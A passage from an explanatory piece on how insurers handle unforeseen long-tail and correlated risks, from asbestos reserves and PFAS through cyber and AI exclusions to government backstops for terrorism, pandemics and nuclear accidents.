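They leave out companies that nobody has yet sued, which was a large omission because the number of defendants rose from 300 in 1982 to at least 6,000 in 2000 and more than 8,400 by 2002. As the big manufacturers went bankrupt, lawyers sued firms with weaker links to asbestos, eventually including a soup company and a maker of baby food. Madigan and Metzner suggest that an insurer should compare its old policies with a list of known defendants and apply a *burn rate*, the share of available cover that past defendants have used up. If 250 earlier defendants each had $500,000 of cover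 and claimed $20 million in total, the burn rate is 16%. Another $100 million of cover sold to listed firms that have not yet claimed would then need a reserve of $16 million. For firms not on the list, Madigan and Metzner add a further sum, which they admit is "very subjective". By their rough calculation, adding 50% to the allowance for further costs from known defendants amounts to assuming 2,000 to 6,000 new ones, which is an assumption that others can dispute.

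### The survival ratio

Outsiders cannot see an insurer's policies, so they use a quicker test called the *survival ratio*, which is the reserve divided by a year's payments. US insurers held $14.5 billion for asbestos at the end of 2024 and paid $1.8 billion that year, according to Risk & Insurance's *A&E Reserves Continue Steady Decline, Even As Asbestos Losses Surge* (2025). The ratio is 8.1, so the reserve will last about eight years if payments stay level and insurers add nothing.

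Payments can jump for reasons unrelated to what an insurer owes. The company in Madigan and Metzner's worked example paid $0.5 million in 1998, when a new claims specialist slowed payments, and $4.5 million in 1999, when the specialist caught up. With a reserve of $9 million in both years, its ratio of reserve to annual payments would have dropped from 18 to 2. Madigan and Metzner smooth out such years, settle on average annual payments of $1 million to $1.5 million, and multiply by 8 to 15 years, which gives an estimate of $8 million to $22.5 million.

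The ratio has also been a poor forecast for the whole industry. In 2009 insurers held $23.2 billion and paid out $2.4 billion, according to *Asbestos and Pollution* (Altonji 2010), a presentation for the rating agency AM Best. At that rate the money would have run out in 2019, after 9.5 years. But insurers paid roughly $37 billion over the next fifteen years and still held $14.5 billion at the end, so they had needed at least $52 billion in 2009, more than twice what they held. The shortfall was about $29 billion, compared with Altonji's estimate of $6.8 billion.

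### Thirty years of estimates

AM Best estimates the total that US insurers will ever pay for asbestos, after recoveries from their reinsurers. Its estimate rose from $40 billion in 1997 to $65 billion in 2001 (Insurance Journal, 2001) and $75 billion in 2009. AM Best later raised it to $85 billion (Canadian Underwriter, *A.M. Best revises estimate for U.S. asbestos insurance losses to $85 billion*, 2012), then to $100 billion in a 2016 report covered by Insurance Journal. AM Best's *Asbestos & Environmental Reserves Continue on a Steady Decline* (December 2025) keeps it at $100 billion.

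| Year of estimate | Estimated total ($bn) | Paid or reserved by then ($bn) | Share of that year's estimate | Share of today's $100bn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 65 | 32 | 49% | 32% |
| 2009 | 75 | 68 | 91% | 68% |
| 2012 | 85 | 74 | 87% | 74% |
| 2016 | 100 | 85 | 85% | 85% |
| 2025 | 100 | 97 | 97% | 97% |

AM Best calls losses "funded" once insurers have paid them or reserved money for them. For asbestos and pollution together, the funded share of estimated total losses rose from 33% in 1994 (Sochurek, 2025) to 97% at the end of 2024. This is progress, but the percentage is only as reliable as the estimate of total losses. In 2009 insurers appeared to have funded 91% of the total, and they had already set aside more than the entire 2001 estimate.

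The last 3% may not be enough. Insurers added $1.5 billion to their expected asbestos losses in 2024, the most in five years, and two more additions of that size would use up the remaining $3 billion. Travelers added another $277 million in the third quarter of 2025, according to Risk & Insurance's *P&C Insurers Face Mounting Asbestos Claims Despite Shrinking Reserves* (2025). S&P Global (2026) reports that known asbestos and pollution accounts again cost CNA's main subsidiary more than it had expected. But AM Best has not raised its estimate for nine years, the longest pause so far.

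The estimates were too low for several reasons. In the mid-1990s insurers widely believed that pollution would cost them far more than asbestos, and that asbestos claims would level off and become less important by the end of the decade. Defendants then went bankrupt, and claimants looked for new ones. Later increases reflected a larger share of mesothelioma claims and a shift towards claims without yearly limits. Bhagavatula, a consulting actuary who allowed for more of these changes, came closer. She put the total at $70 billion in 2001 and $85 billion in 2010, each time above AM Best, but even the top of her 2010 range, $95 billion, was too low.

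AM Best's pollution estimate was too high and fell from $56 billion to $46 billion over the same period. In 1997, an industry-wide margin of 52% on the two estimates combined would have covered today's figures, while asbestos alone needed 150%. A shared margin can therefore be smaller than separate ones if the money can go to whichever liability exceeds its estimate, but money could not move freely between competing insurers. Most insurers absorbed their losses, but asbestos and pollution liabilities contributed to the failures of Bedivere in 2021 and Arrowood in 2023.

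### Lloyd's and Equitas

At Lloyd's, some of the cost of underestimating asbestos claims fell on members who had joined decades after the policies were sold. The market's capital came from individual members, called Names, who had unlimited liability for losses. A syndicate existed for one year at a time. It normally closed its accounts after three years by paying a later year's syndicate to take over any remaining claims. Old asbestos liabilities therefore passed from one group of Names to the next, each time at a price based on the current estimate. When that estimate proved too low, the Names who then held the liabilities had to pay the difference. The market lost about £8 billion for the years 1988 to 1992, much of it on asbestos, and the losses ruined many Names.

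In 1996 Lloyd's moved the non-life liabilities for 1992 and earlier years into a new company, Equitas. The Names paid Equitas premiums to take over the claims. New investors could then put money into Lloyd's without taking on the old liabilities, and one specialist staff could handle claims that had been spread across hundreds of syndicates. But nobody knew whether Equitas had enough money to pay every claim, and if it ran out, policyholders could still pursue the Names.

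Warren Buffett's Berkshire Hathaway largely removed that danger. Under a deal agreed in 2006, it took over handling the claims and promised up to $7 billion of cover beyond Equitas's existing reserves. In 2009 the High Court in London approved a transfer that ended the Names' liability under English law. The separation made clear who would pay if the estimate was wrong and let a well-capitalised buyer set a price for taking on the risk, up to a stated limit, but it did not improve the estimate.

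### What insurers changed

Insurers began to exclude asbestos from new policies in the late 1970s, starting with those sold to the main manufacturers. Cross and Doucette found that many insurers still did not routinely exclude it in 1997, although Madigan and Metzner wrote a few years later that almost all general liability policies issued after 1986 had exclusions that held up in court. Insurers can exclude only hazards that somebody can name, and an exclusion doesn't affect policies already sold. Insurers have since added exclusions for cyber losses and AI.

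An *aggregate limit* caps the total a policy pays in a year, whether or not the policy names the hazard. The American standard policy had long had one for injuries caused by products, and in 1986 it gained another for most other claims. An insurer can now add up its limits to find the most it could owe in compensation from any cause. Legal costs are often extra, and in Madigan and Metzner's example they were larger than the compensation.

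*Claims-made* cover goes further by paying only for claims that arrive during the policy year, usually including those for injuries in earlier years back to an agreed date. If the insurer with the glue claims had sold claims-made cover, only its current policy would pay, rather than all twenty, and it could charge more or exclude glue at the next renewal. If it excluded glue, its customers would have no insurance against later claims for glue injuries they had already caused. The loss would remain, and smaller firms would bear more of it. Claims-made policies became normal for doctors, lawyers and company directors, while most general liability insurance remained on the occurrence basis.

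Insurers now also review these liabilities regularly, and since the 1990s American companies have disclosed their asbestos and pollution reserves and payments in a footnote to their annual accounts. The footnote lets readers check old estimates, as the calculation for 2009 did, which was not possible while asbestos liabilities were building up. Altonji's questions for an insurer include how old its detailed study is and how well its earlier projections have held up.

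### PFAS as the current test

PFAS are a family of thousands of synthetic chemicals that manufacturers have used since the 1940s in non-stick pans, waterproof clothing and firefighting foam. Like asbestos fibres, they are useful because they are durable, but this also makes them build up in water and in people's blood. Researchers have linked some of them to kidney cancer and other diseases. The American manufacturer 3M announced in 2000 that it would stop making one of the main types. In 2023 it agreed to pay American water suppliers at least $10.3 billion.

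PFAS are now a known hazard, and insurers have changed new policies in response. The 1986 standard policy already had a broad pollution exclusion, but courts disagree about whether that exclusion applies to PFAS. The body that drafts American standard policies added specific PFAS exclusions in 2023, 23 years after 3M's announcement. Occurrence policies from before 1986 are as open-ended for PFAS as they were for asbestos.

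PFAS has barely affected insurers' reserves for those old policies. Sochurek noted that AM Best had left its pollution estimate unchanged since its report on 2020, despite PFAS and other new concerns, and the next report did not raise it either. At the end of 2024 US insurers held $4.5 billion for all pollution claims, less than half of what 3M alone had agreed to pay. The comparison is rough, because insurers may owe only a small part of 3M's bill, and AM Best may be right to expect exclusions and policy limits to hold. But the asbestos estimates were also low while the main legal questions were open. Insurers have learned from asbestos to limit the cover they sell in new policies. The same experience is a reason to go through their old policies now, to see which customers made or used PFAS and how much cover those customers have left.

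## Limiting cover after a surprise: cyber losses and AI exclusions

Before an insurer can limit what it pays for a new peril, it has to find its *silent cover*, which is cover for a peril that a policy neither names nor excludes. For example, a factory's fire policy may never mention computers, but it will normally cover a fire that a hacker starts by overheating a machine. In the past decade insurers have searched their policies for silent cover twice, first for cyber losses and then for AI. They limited cyber cover after an attack that cost them more than $3 billion, and began to exclude AI before it had caused them any large loss.

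### Pricing, capping or excluding a new peril

An underwriter first finds the policies that would pay for the new peril and estimates how many of them a single event could trigger. The underwriter can then name the peril and charge for it, cap what each policy pays for it, or exclude it. The Prudential Regulation Authority set out these options for cyber cover in July 2017. It also told insurers to test themselves against cyber losses as severe as those expected once in 200 years, including losses that spread through a shared cloud provider.

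The firm that insures 1,000 warehouses holds 130 against expected losses of 100. Suppose its policies also cover work stoppages and do not mention software. The firm discovers that 600 of its customers run the same stock-control program. If a faulty update stopped work at all 600 and each claimed 0.5, the firm would owe 300, more than twice what it holds.

If the firm puts the chance of such a failure at 1% a year, the expected cost is 3 a year, or 0.005 for each of the 600 policies. As with the glue, that amount covers only the average, so the firm would also need more capital or reinsurance. If the firm instead caps each policy's payout for a software failure at 0.05, the worst case falls to 30, which equals its capital. An exclusion reduces it to zero. The firm only has to count the customers who share the program to set the cap, whereas the price depends entirely on the 1%, which is a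 guess. Claims-made cover would not help, because all the claims would arrive in the same week.

### NotPetya and the war exclusion

NotPetya was malicious software that spread around the world on 27 June 2017. Hackers had broken into a Ukrainian company and hidden NotPetya in updates to an accounting program that many firms in Ukraine used. The American drug maker Merck ran the accounting program on a server in Ukraine. According to *Merck & Co., Inc. v. Ace American Insurance Company* (2023), a ruling by the Appellate Division of New Jersey's Superior Court, NotPetya infected about 10,000 of Merck's computers within ninety seconds and more than 40,000 in the end.

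The attack did about $10 billion of damage, of which insurers bore more than $3 billion, according to *Could NotPetya's Tail Be Growing?*, a 2019 analysis by the insurance data company Verisk. About 85% of the insured loss fell on property policies with silent cover, and two companies' losses made up more than 80% of it. Total damage was a poor guide to the insurers' share, since WannaCry, another 2017 attack, did $4 billion of damage but cost insurers only $50–60 million.

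Early estimates missed most of the silent cover. The first figure for Merck was $275 million, reported in Artemis' *PCS puts Merck malware cyber loss estimate at $275m*. It came from a new service that tracked losses under policies naming cyber. A year later, Evans (2018) reported a figure of about $2 billion in *Petya cyber industry loss passes $3bn driven by Merck & silent cyber*.

Merck had $1.75 billion of "all risks" property cover above a deductible of $150 million. An all-risks policy pays for damage from any cause it does not exclude, whether or not the policy lists that cause. Merck's policies named corrupted software as a form of damage, so the industry's label of "silent" cyber cover only partly fits them. But they excluded "hostile or warlike action" by a government or its agents. The insurers' consultants concluded that people working for Russia had very likely launched NotPetya,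 and most of the insurers refused to pay.

The insurers argued in court that "hostile" covered any government action that reflected ill will. New Jersey's Appellate Division disagreed in May 2023. The state's courts read exclusions narrowly, and the judges held that this one required military action. The trial judge had also noted that cyberattacks by governments had become more common and that the insurers had not changed their wording. Eight insurers were still in the case, with $699 million at stake. Merck settled in January 2024, just before the state's supreme court was to hear the appeal, according to Bloomberg Law's *Merck $1.4 Billion Cyberhack Settlement Ends 'Warlike' Act Claim* (2024). The food company Mondelez, which had sued Zurich for more than $100 million in a similar dispute, settled in 2022, according to Cybersecurity Dive. Both settlements were confidential.

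Selby, a critic of the trial ruling, told S&P Global that it was like saying a virus exclusion written in 2018 would not apply to Covid. The comparison is not quite fair, because Covid is plainly caused by a virus, while damage to an accounting program's customers is much less plainly warlike. The case is still a warning to insurers who rely on a broad old exclusion to protect them from new perils. The policy limit was more dependable, because Merck's property insurers could not owe more than $1.75 billion whatever the courts decided about war.

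### Lloyd's rules on cyber cover

In July 2019 Lloyd's told its underwriters to end silent cyber cover. *Providing clarity for Lloyd's customers on coverage for cyber exposures* (Dunn, 2019) required every policy on a customer's own property to affirm or exclude cyber cover from January 2020, with liability policies and reinsurance to follow. Where local law prevented a change of wording, underwriters had to count these policies as covering cyber when they added up their exposure. Underwriters could comply by affirming cover, so the rule did not force them to reduce it.

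Lloyd's went further in 2022 and restricted cover for state-backed attacks in policies sold specifically for cyber losses. It reasoned that a state may attack another to cause widespread failure. Syndicates responded with many different clauses, which *State backed cyber attack wordings* (Turk, 2024) sorts into seven types. The strictest excludes every state-backed attack. Type 2 excludes attacks that are part of a war and any other state-backed attack that significantly impairs a country. Type 3 is similar, but outside a war it still covers losses beyond the impaired country's borders. From July 2024, Lloyd's banned policies without an adequate clause. From January 2025, it also banned clauses that still covered wartime attacks outside the warring states, though a syndicate could sell that cover explicitly.

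If an attack like NotPetya crippled Ukraine outside any war, an American victim would get nothing under type 2 but could claim under type 3. If the attack were part of a war, the victim could claim under neither. James Burns of the insurer CFC defended the new wordings as aimed only at attacks that would stop a country from functioning. United Policyholders' *Merck's $1.4 billion cyberattack claim* also quotes him as saying that companies like Merck should have had clear cover for NotPetya. Whether they would have it now depends on which clause the policy contains and whether anyone can show which state was responsible.

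### Correlated losses in the CrowdStrike outage

On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike released a faulty update that crashed millions of Windows computers. A coding error caused the crashes, and CrowdStrike quickly withdrew the update. Parametrix's *CrowdStrike to Cost Fortune 500 $5.4 billion* (2024) estimated the direct cost to the 500 largest American companies, excluding Microsoft. The outage hit 125 of them, including all six airlines on the list. Parametrix expected insurance to pay no more than 10% to 20% of the $5.4 billion, because the companies had large deductibles and low policy limits.

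*A Closer Look* (2024), by the reinsurance broker Guy Carpenter, estimated the worldwide insured loss from the CrowdStrike outage at $300 million to $1 billion. CyberCube, which models cyber risk, estimated it at $400 million to $1.5 billion, or 3–10% of a year's cyber premiums. The update affected fewer than 1% of companies with cyber insurance. Their policies typically began to pay only after an interruption of 4 to 12 hours, so many firms had time to recover before cover began. A year later, industry sources told Insurance Insider US that the financial effect on insurers had been negligible (*The legacy of CrowdStrike's outage, one year on*).

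The outage showed that an airline and a hospital with nothing else in common can fail in the same hour because they share a supplier. An insurer that spreads its policies across industries may have less protection than it thinks. Parametrix recommends spreading them across technology suppliers and company sizes too. The outage is much weaker evidence of how bad a correlated loss can get, because CyberCube rated it as a loss to expect every two to six years, well short of the extremes that insurers model. Smaller events can also add up. Guy Carpenter counted five mid-sized cyber events since May 2023 and calculated that together they could cost insurers more than 10% of premiums if they all fell in one contract period.

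### Excluding AI before the losses

In July 2025 the Insurance Services Office, a Verisk subsidiary that drafts standard American policies, published exclusions for generative AI. The three that have attracted the most interest are *endorsements*, pages that change an existing policy, and insurers have been able to use them since January 2026.

| Endorsement | Policy it changes | Cover it removes |
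|---|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | General liability | Bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury |
| CG 40 48 | General liability | Personal and advertising injury only |
| CG 35 08 | Products and completed operations | Bodily injury and property damage |

"Personal and advertising injury" includes harms such as defamation. The products policy pays for harm from goods a firm has sold or work it has finished. All three endorsements apply to injury "arising out of" generative AI. Insurance Services Office's *Exclusion* (2025), the text of CG 40 48, defines generative AI as a machine-learning system that can create content or responses. Suppose a paint shop's chatbot tells a customer to mix two products that give off a poisonous gas, and later accuses a rival shop of fraud. With CG 40 47 the shop has no cover for either claim, while with CG 40 48 it still has cover for the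 poisoning.

The insurer Berkley has a broader exclusion for policies that protect company directors, professionals and trustees. Jones Day's *"A-Eye" on Coverage* quotes the exclusion's definition of AI, which includes any machine-based system that infers from its input how to produce predictions, recommendations or decisions. Reuters (2025) noted that a statistical model might qualify, and reported that another insurer, Cincinnati, had filed an exclusion using similar definitions. Jones Day, a law firm that advises policyholders, expects courts to read such exclusions narrowly. *Merck* supports that view, but no leading case has yet tested an AI exclusion.

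Insurers have filed the new forms quickly. The insurance seller Trades Coverage counted 4,078 state-level records of AI exclusions by 31 July 2026, up from zero in mid-2025, according to Rosanes in *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy*. Of these, 2,369 were in force. The count does not show how many customers have lost cover, since one insurer may file the same form in many states. Joe Lam of Verisk, who helped write the endorsements, said he did not know how many insurers were adopting them, according to Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026).

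Some insurers sell explicit AI cover. AXA XL offers an addition to its cyber policies for businesses that develop their own generative models, according to Business Insurance's *Insurers, brokers adjust as AI exclusions emerge*. The addition covers tampering with training data, failure to obtain rights to material, and some regulatory violations. The cyber insurer Coalition also sells explicit AI cover, and the reinsurer Munich Re has insured the performance of AI models since 2018. But Fenwick's *The End of 'Silent AI'?* says these products are still at an early stage and not widely adopted. It adds that some companies are considering captives, insurers that a company owns to cover its own risks.

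The first AI exclusions came unusually early. Asbestos and cyber exclusions followed large losses, but when the first AI exclusions appeared, the investment firm Evercore ISI knew of no insurance losses from generative AI (Musselwhite, 2025, *Insurers expected to introduce GenAI liability exclusions*). Lawsuits over AI were already increasing, so insurers had some reason to expect claims.

### What an exclusion costs

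The case for excluding a risk is strongest where one fault could harm many of an insurer's customers at once. Businesses in every industry use the same few AI models, and nobody has enough history to estimate how often a serious fault will occur. An insurer that covers this risk without naming it in the policy collects no premium for it and may not know how much it could owe.

But exclusions also deprive insurers of the claims data they need to set a price. In February 2024, a cyberattack on Change Healthcare, which handles American medical payments, threatened the income of many doctors and hospitals. Its owner, UnitedHealth, advanced them cash, which probably prevented a wave of insurance claims. CyberCube called this fortunate for insurers but "a missed opportunity to learn". An exclusion removes that opportunity every year. Without claims, actuaries cannot estimate a price, which gives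 insurers a reason to keep the exclusion. People outside insurance who want to know how often AI causes harm also lose a source of evidence.

The loss remains even when the policy excludes it, as with an exclusion for glue. If the paint shop can't pay the poisoned customer, the customer or the state bears the loss.

Lam replies that underwriters who cannot exclude a risk they do not understand "might just walk away", leaving the shop without cover for fires or falls either. Insurers can also point to cyber, where explicit policies took over much of the risk. Premiums for explicit cover rose from $4.1 billion in 2020 to $9.1 billion in 2024, when customers reported nearly 50,000 claims, according to the *Report on the Cybersecurity Insurance Market* (2025) by the NAIC, the association of American state insurance regulators. These claims are probably more useful for pricing than the old silent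 ones, which insurers might have recorded as property damage.

This is a good reply for cyber, though the growth in premiums overstates the growth in protection. US-based insurers' premiums rose 157% over those four years, while their number of policies rose 9%. The reply is weaker for AI so far, because cyber already had an established market for explicit cover when Lloyd's acted, whereas Rosanes reports no replacement from state-licensed insurers for the excluded AI cover.

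A low cap would often be a better compromise than an exclusion. If the warehouse firm pays up to 0.05 for each software failure, it limits its loss to 30 and still learns how often failures happen. It learns less about their size, because a claim that reaches the cap shows only that the loss was at least that large.

### Choosing which perils to watch

Many large insurers have an emerging-risk committee that identifies new perils for underwriters to look for. At the reinsurer Swiss Re, employees send early signs of new risks to a system called SONAR. A team of specialists groups related signs into themes and judges how large each theme's effect could be, how soon it might arrive and which types of policy it would hit. Swiss Re has published a selection of these themes every year since 2013. The ratings can help a firm decide which policies to read first, but they are not probabilities, and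 the firm cannot use them to set prices.

Insurers do not always act on such warnings in time. Musselwhite reports that 55% of insurers in a late 2024 Verisk survey were moderately or extremely concerned that generative AI would lead to product liability claims within two years. Verisk published its exclusions in July 2025. The response to cyber risk took much longer. The Prudential Regulation Authority finished a review of cyber cover in June 2016 and wrote to insurers about it that November. NotPetya struck in June 2017, and Lloyd's rule for property policies took effect in January 2020.

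## Passing the largest losses to the state: terrorism and pandemic schemes

Some losses that insurers exclude are too large for their customers to bear. A government can offer a backstop without holding the money in advance, because it can borrow after a disaster and recover the cost from taxpayers or policyholders over many years. The United States and Britain both set up backstops for terrorism after private cover had disappeared. The United States also created one for nuclear accidents before any large accident had happened, but failed to agree on one for pandemics.

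### Why private cover withdraws

Suppose 40 of the 1,000 insured warehouses stand around one port. Each is insured for 5, so a bomb that destroyed the port would cost the firm 200. The firm holds 130 and pays a reinsurer to cover any loss above that.

Then terrorists blow up a port in another country, and nobody knows whether more attacks will follow. If the yearly chance of an attack on the firm's own port is 1 in 1,000, the expected cost is 0.2. If the chance is 1 in 100, it is 2. The reinsurer can argue for the higher figure and the firm for the lower one, but neither can show that its figure is right, so they may never agree on a price.

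Reinsurance contracts usually last a year, and many begin on 1 January, so most of the world's reinsurers can stop covering the same peril on the same day. If they dropped terrorism, the firm would face a possible loss of 200 with only 130 to pay it. It would have to exclude terrorism as well, or stop insuring much of the port.

### Terrorism cover after 11 September 2001

Before the attacks of 11 September, standard American commercial policies covered terrorism, either explicitly or because they did not exclude it (Hemenway 2026, *Federal Terrorism Insurance Backstop Prompted by 9/11 Still Waits for Reauthorization*). Most insurers underrated the hazard, making no separate charge for it even though terrorists had already bombed the World Trade Center in 1993. The attacks cost insurers more than $30 billion, and reinsurers bore over half of it.

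Reinsurers then began to exclude terrorism as contracts came up for renewal. Insurers asked state regulators for permission to do the same, and by early 2002 most regulators had agreed. But insurers could not exclude terrorism from workers' compensation, because state laws require it to cover injuries at work whatever the cause. An insurer that covered thousands of office workers in one tower was therefore still liable for terrorism injuries after its reinsurers had stopped covering them.

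Building projects stalled because lenders required terrorism cover, according to Insurance Journal's *Bill to Extend Federal Terrorism Insurance Backstop Introduced in Senate Committee* (2026). In 2002 the Real Estate Roundtable, a property lobby group, counted $15.5 billion of stalled or cancelled projects in 17 states. A sponsor of the current renewal goes further, blaming the lack of cover for destabilising the whole economy (Office of Senator Mike Crapo, *Crapo Joins Bipartisan Group of Lawmakers to Introduce Legislation*). These accounts come mainly from people who wanted a backstop, and the country was also coming out of a recession. The link between cover and lending is still plausible, because a bank that lends against a building loses its security if the building is destroyed while uninsured.

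### How the US Act divides a loss

Congress passed the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act (TRIA) in November 2002. Commercial insurers must offer terrorism cover, but customers need not buy it, as the law blog InsureReinsure's *Congress Moves to Extend the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act Until 2034* (2026) explains. The government charges insurers nothing in advance for its promise to cover part of their terrorism losses. Under the current terms, it pays only after several conditions are met.

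Before the government pays, the Secretary of the Treasury must certify the attack as an act of terrorism. To qualify, it must be a violent or dangerous act intended to coerce American civilians or the US government, and it must cause more than $5 million of insured losses. The industry's losses from certified attacks that year must also exceed a trigger of $200 million. Each insurer then bears a deductible equal to 20% of the premium it earned the year before on the types of policy the Act covers. Above the deductible, the government pays 80% of the insurer's loss and the insurer pays the rest.

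An insurer with $1 billion of relevant premium has a deductible of $200 million. If it loses $700 million, the government pays 80% of the $500 million above the deductible, or $400 million. The insurer bears the other $300 million, made up of its deductible and the remaining $100 million. The table shows how the division changes with the size of the loss, provided the industry's total losses have passed the trigger.

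| Insurer's loss ($m) | Insurer bears ($m) | Government pays ($m) |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | 150 | 0 |
| 700 | 300 | 400 |
| 2,000 | 560 | 1,440 |

The deductible is a percentage of an insurer's premium, so it does not depend on how much the insurer could lose in one place. A small insurer with $50 million of premium and the same $700 million loss would have a deductible of only $10 million, but it would also owe 20% of the remaining $690 million. The total of $148 million is almost three years' premium and could easily ruin the insurer.

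Under the Act, once insured losses from certified attacks reach $100 billion in a year, neither the government nor any insurer that has met its deductible has to pay more, so policyholders receive only part of their claims. In 2006 the American Academy of Actuaries estimated that a large nuclear, chemical or biological attack on New York could cause $778 billion of insured losses. If all of that were covered and the $100 billion cap held, policyholders would receive about 13 cents for each dollar of loss.

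Afterwards the Treasury recovers money through surcharges on commercial policies. If the $700 million in the example were the industry's entire loss, the Treasury would have to collect 140% of its $400 million, or $560 million. Customers of every insurer would pay, including businesses that had never bought terrorism cover. This duty weakens as attacks get bigger. Once insurers' own share of the losses reaches a threshold based on the sum of all their deductibles, the Treasury can choose whether to collect anything.

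### The renewal of the Act

Congress intended the programme to last three years but has renewed it four times, and it now expires at the end of 2027. The government has never paid a claim under it.

The House of Representatives voted 373 to 15 on 29 June 2026 to extend the federal terrorism insurance program to 2034, according to the trade publication Carrier Management (2026). The bill, printed in the Congressional Record (2026), would raise the minimum loss for certification from $5 million to $10 million from 2029, which its sponsor, Mike Flood, described as keeping pace with inflation. It would also give the Treasury 90 days after announcing a review of an attack to decide whether to certify it, with a possible extension to one year after the damage.

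The Treasury currently has no deadline for deciding whether to certify an attack. After the Boston Marathon bombing in 2013, insurers waited for a ruling that the Treasury never gave. The bill would only partly solve this, because the Treasury would still decide whether to begin a review. If it began one and missed the deadline, it could no longer certify the attack, and insurers would get no federal help.

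The Senate passed its own bill on 28 September without a recorded vote (Hemenway, 2026, *Full Senate Passes Measure to Reauthorize Federal Terrorism Insurance Backstop*). The *Terrorism Risk Insurance Program Reauthorization Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026), as introduced in April, only extended the programme to 2034 and moved the dates for collecting surcharges. The House and Senate versions differed on "key thresholds" (Rosanes, 2026, *Senate passes TRIA extension as House-Senate differences await resolution*). Neither had become law by 4 December, but House leaders had scheduled the Senate's bill for 8 December (Newsroom America, 2026, *House to Vote on Postal Facility Namings, Stock Trading Ban*). If the House passes that text unchanged, it will go to the president.

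Insurers have reason to want a decision well before the end of 2027. A one-year policy sold in February 2027 will run into 2028, and the insurer has to price it without knowing whether the government will share a loss that year.

### Pool Re and a guarantee with a price

Britain faced the same problem nine years before the United States. The Irish Republican Army bombed the Baltic Exchange in the City of London in April 1992, and reinsurers announced they would stop covering terrorism in Britain from the following January. In 1993 the government and the insurance industry founded Pool Re, a reinsurer owned by the insurers that use it.

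Members offer terrorism cover to commercial property customers who ask for it, and pass most of the risk to Pool Re for a premium. The premium depends partly on location, so a building in central London costs more to cover than one in a small town. After an attack, members first bear a fixed share of the loss, and Pool Re pays the rest from its fund. If the fund runs out, the British Treasury lends Pool Re money without limit, and Pool Re repays it from later premiums.

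Pool Re also pays the Treasury for this guarantee. Under terms agreed in 2015, the Treasury received half of Pool Re's premiums and a quarter of any annual surplus. Pool Re has paid more than £600 million in claims and has never had to call on the guarantee.

A British business therefore pays something for its terrorism risk every year, whereas American policyholders pay the surcharge only after an attack. The British price still has to be negotiated, because nobody can calculate how often Pool Re will exhaust its fund.

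### Covid-19 and the failure to agree a pandemic backstop

Governments closed businesses in much of the world in the spring of 2020, and many owners claimed on business interruption insurance, which replaces income lost when a firm cannot trade. Most such policies pay only if property has suffered physical loss or damage. Thousands of American businesses sued, arguing that a virus in the air or an order to close met this condition, but most judges disagreed. Many policies also contained a virus exclusion that the industry's drafting body had introduced in 2006, after SARS.

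British policies more often covered closures caused by an infectious disease near the premises, for example within 25 miles. Insurers argued that a local outbreak had not caused the loss, because the national lockdown would have closed the business anyway. In January 2021 the Supreme Court rejected this argument in a test case brought by the Financial Conduct Authority, which estimated that the outcome could affect 370,000 policyholders. The court held that each case of the disease had contributed equally to the government's decision to impose the lockdown. Insurers had priced this cover for local outbreaks, but it also applied to a pandemic that hit all their customers at once.

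American insurers said they could not have paid. Their largest trade association estimated that small businesses alone were losing between $255 billion and $431 billion a month, while all US property and casualty insurers together held about $800 billion of capital. Paying those losses would have used up the capital in two to three months, leaving nothing for other claims such as fires and car accidents. The association had an interest in a high estimate, but even losses at a quarter of its lower figure would have used up the capital in just over a year.

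In May 2020 Carolyn Maloney, a member of Congress from New York, introduced a Pandemic Risk Insurance Act modelled on TRIA. The government would have paid 95% of an insurer's losses above a deductible, up to a total of $750 billion a year. On the trade association's lower estimate, small businesses could have used up that amount in three months. The main insurance associations did not want to cover even the remaining 5%. They proposed that businesses buy aid directly from the government, with insurers only helping to sell it. Chubb, one of the largest American insurers, proposed a plan in which insurers would take some of the risk.

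Neither Maloney's bill nor the alternatives became law, partly because the insurers disagreed and partly because the bill covered only future pandemics, so it offered nothing to the businesses that were then closing. Congress was already sending small firms about $800 billion through the Paycheck Protection Program, and owners could reasonably expect similar help next time without paying a premium. Lenders generally did not insist on pandemic cover, so its absence did not halt construction as the loss of terrorism cover had.

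Narrower schemes did better. Film and television producers could not get insurance against Covid, and without it they could not raise money. In July 2020 the British government promised up to £500 million to compensate productions that Covid delayed or stopped. A producer paid 1% of the budget and could claim up to £5 million. The scheme covered more than 1,000 productions before it ended in 2022. The government also guaranteed up to £10 billion of trade credit insurance, which pays suppliers when their customers go bankrupt.

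Small schemes could also fail to meet people's needs. A British scheme for live events, launched in 2021, charged 5% of the insured value and paid only if the authorities legally prevented an event from going ahead. It did not cover performers falling ill or rules that cut audience numbers, and few organisers bought it.

### Nuclear liability before any large accident

Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957, the year the first full-scale American nuclear power station began operating. Companies were reluctant to build reactors without liability cover, and insurers would offer only $60 million per reactor. The government promised another $500 million and capped total liability for an accident at the combined $560 million. A study for the Atomic Energy Commission had just estimated that the worst accident could cause $7 billion of property damage, so the combined sum would cover about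 8% of it.

As the industry grew, Congress moved the cost from the government to the operators. Operators now carry $500 million of private insurance for each site. If an accident costs more, every operator in the country must contribute up to about $158 million for each of its reactors, which raises the total available to roughly $16 billion. Operators pay these contributions only after an accident, so they don't need to keep the money in a fund. Above that level, Congress has promised only to consider what else to do. In 2024 it extended the scheme to 2065.

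The scheme paid about $71 million after Three Mile Island, including living expenses for families who had left the area. This was well within the site's private insurance. After the Fukushima accident in Japan, the plant's operator has paid more than ¥10 trillion in compensation, several times what the American scheme could raise.

### Free guarantees, prevention and crowding out

Critics of TRIA object that the government gives away valuable cover. The owners of tall buildings in large cities benefit most, while small-town shops would help to pay the surcharges. Supporters point out that the surcharges recover more than the government spends on a moderate attack. The budget estimate in the Congressional Record supports them, projecting that the House bill would raise both spending and revenue by several billion dollars and reduce the deficit by more than $1 billion. But such an estimate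 requires an assumption about how often attacks will occur, and the programme has no past claims on which to base one. The estimate also does not address the objection about fairness, and after the largest attacks the Treasury might recover nothing. Pool Re's charges show that a government can charge for cover in advance and vary the price by location.

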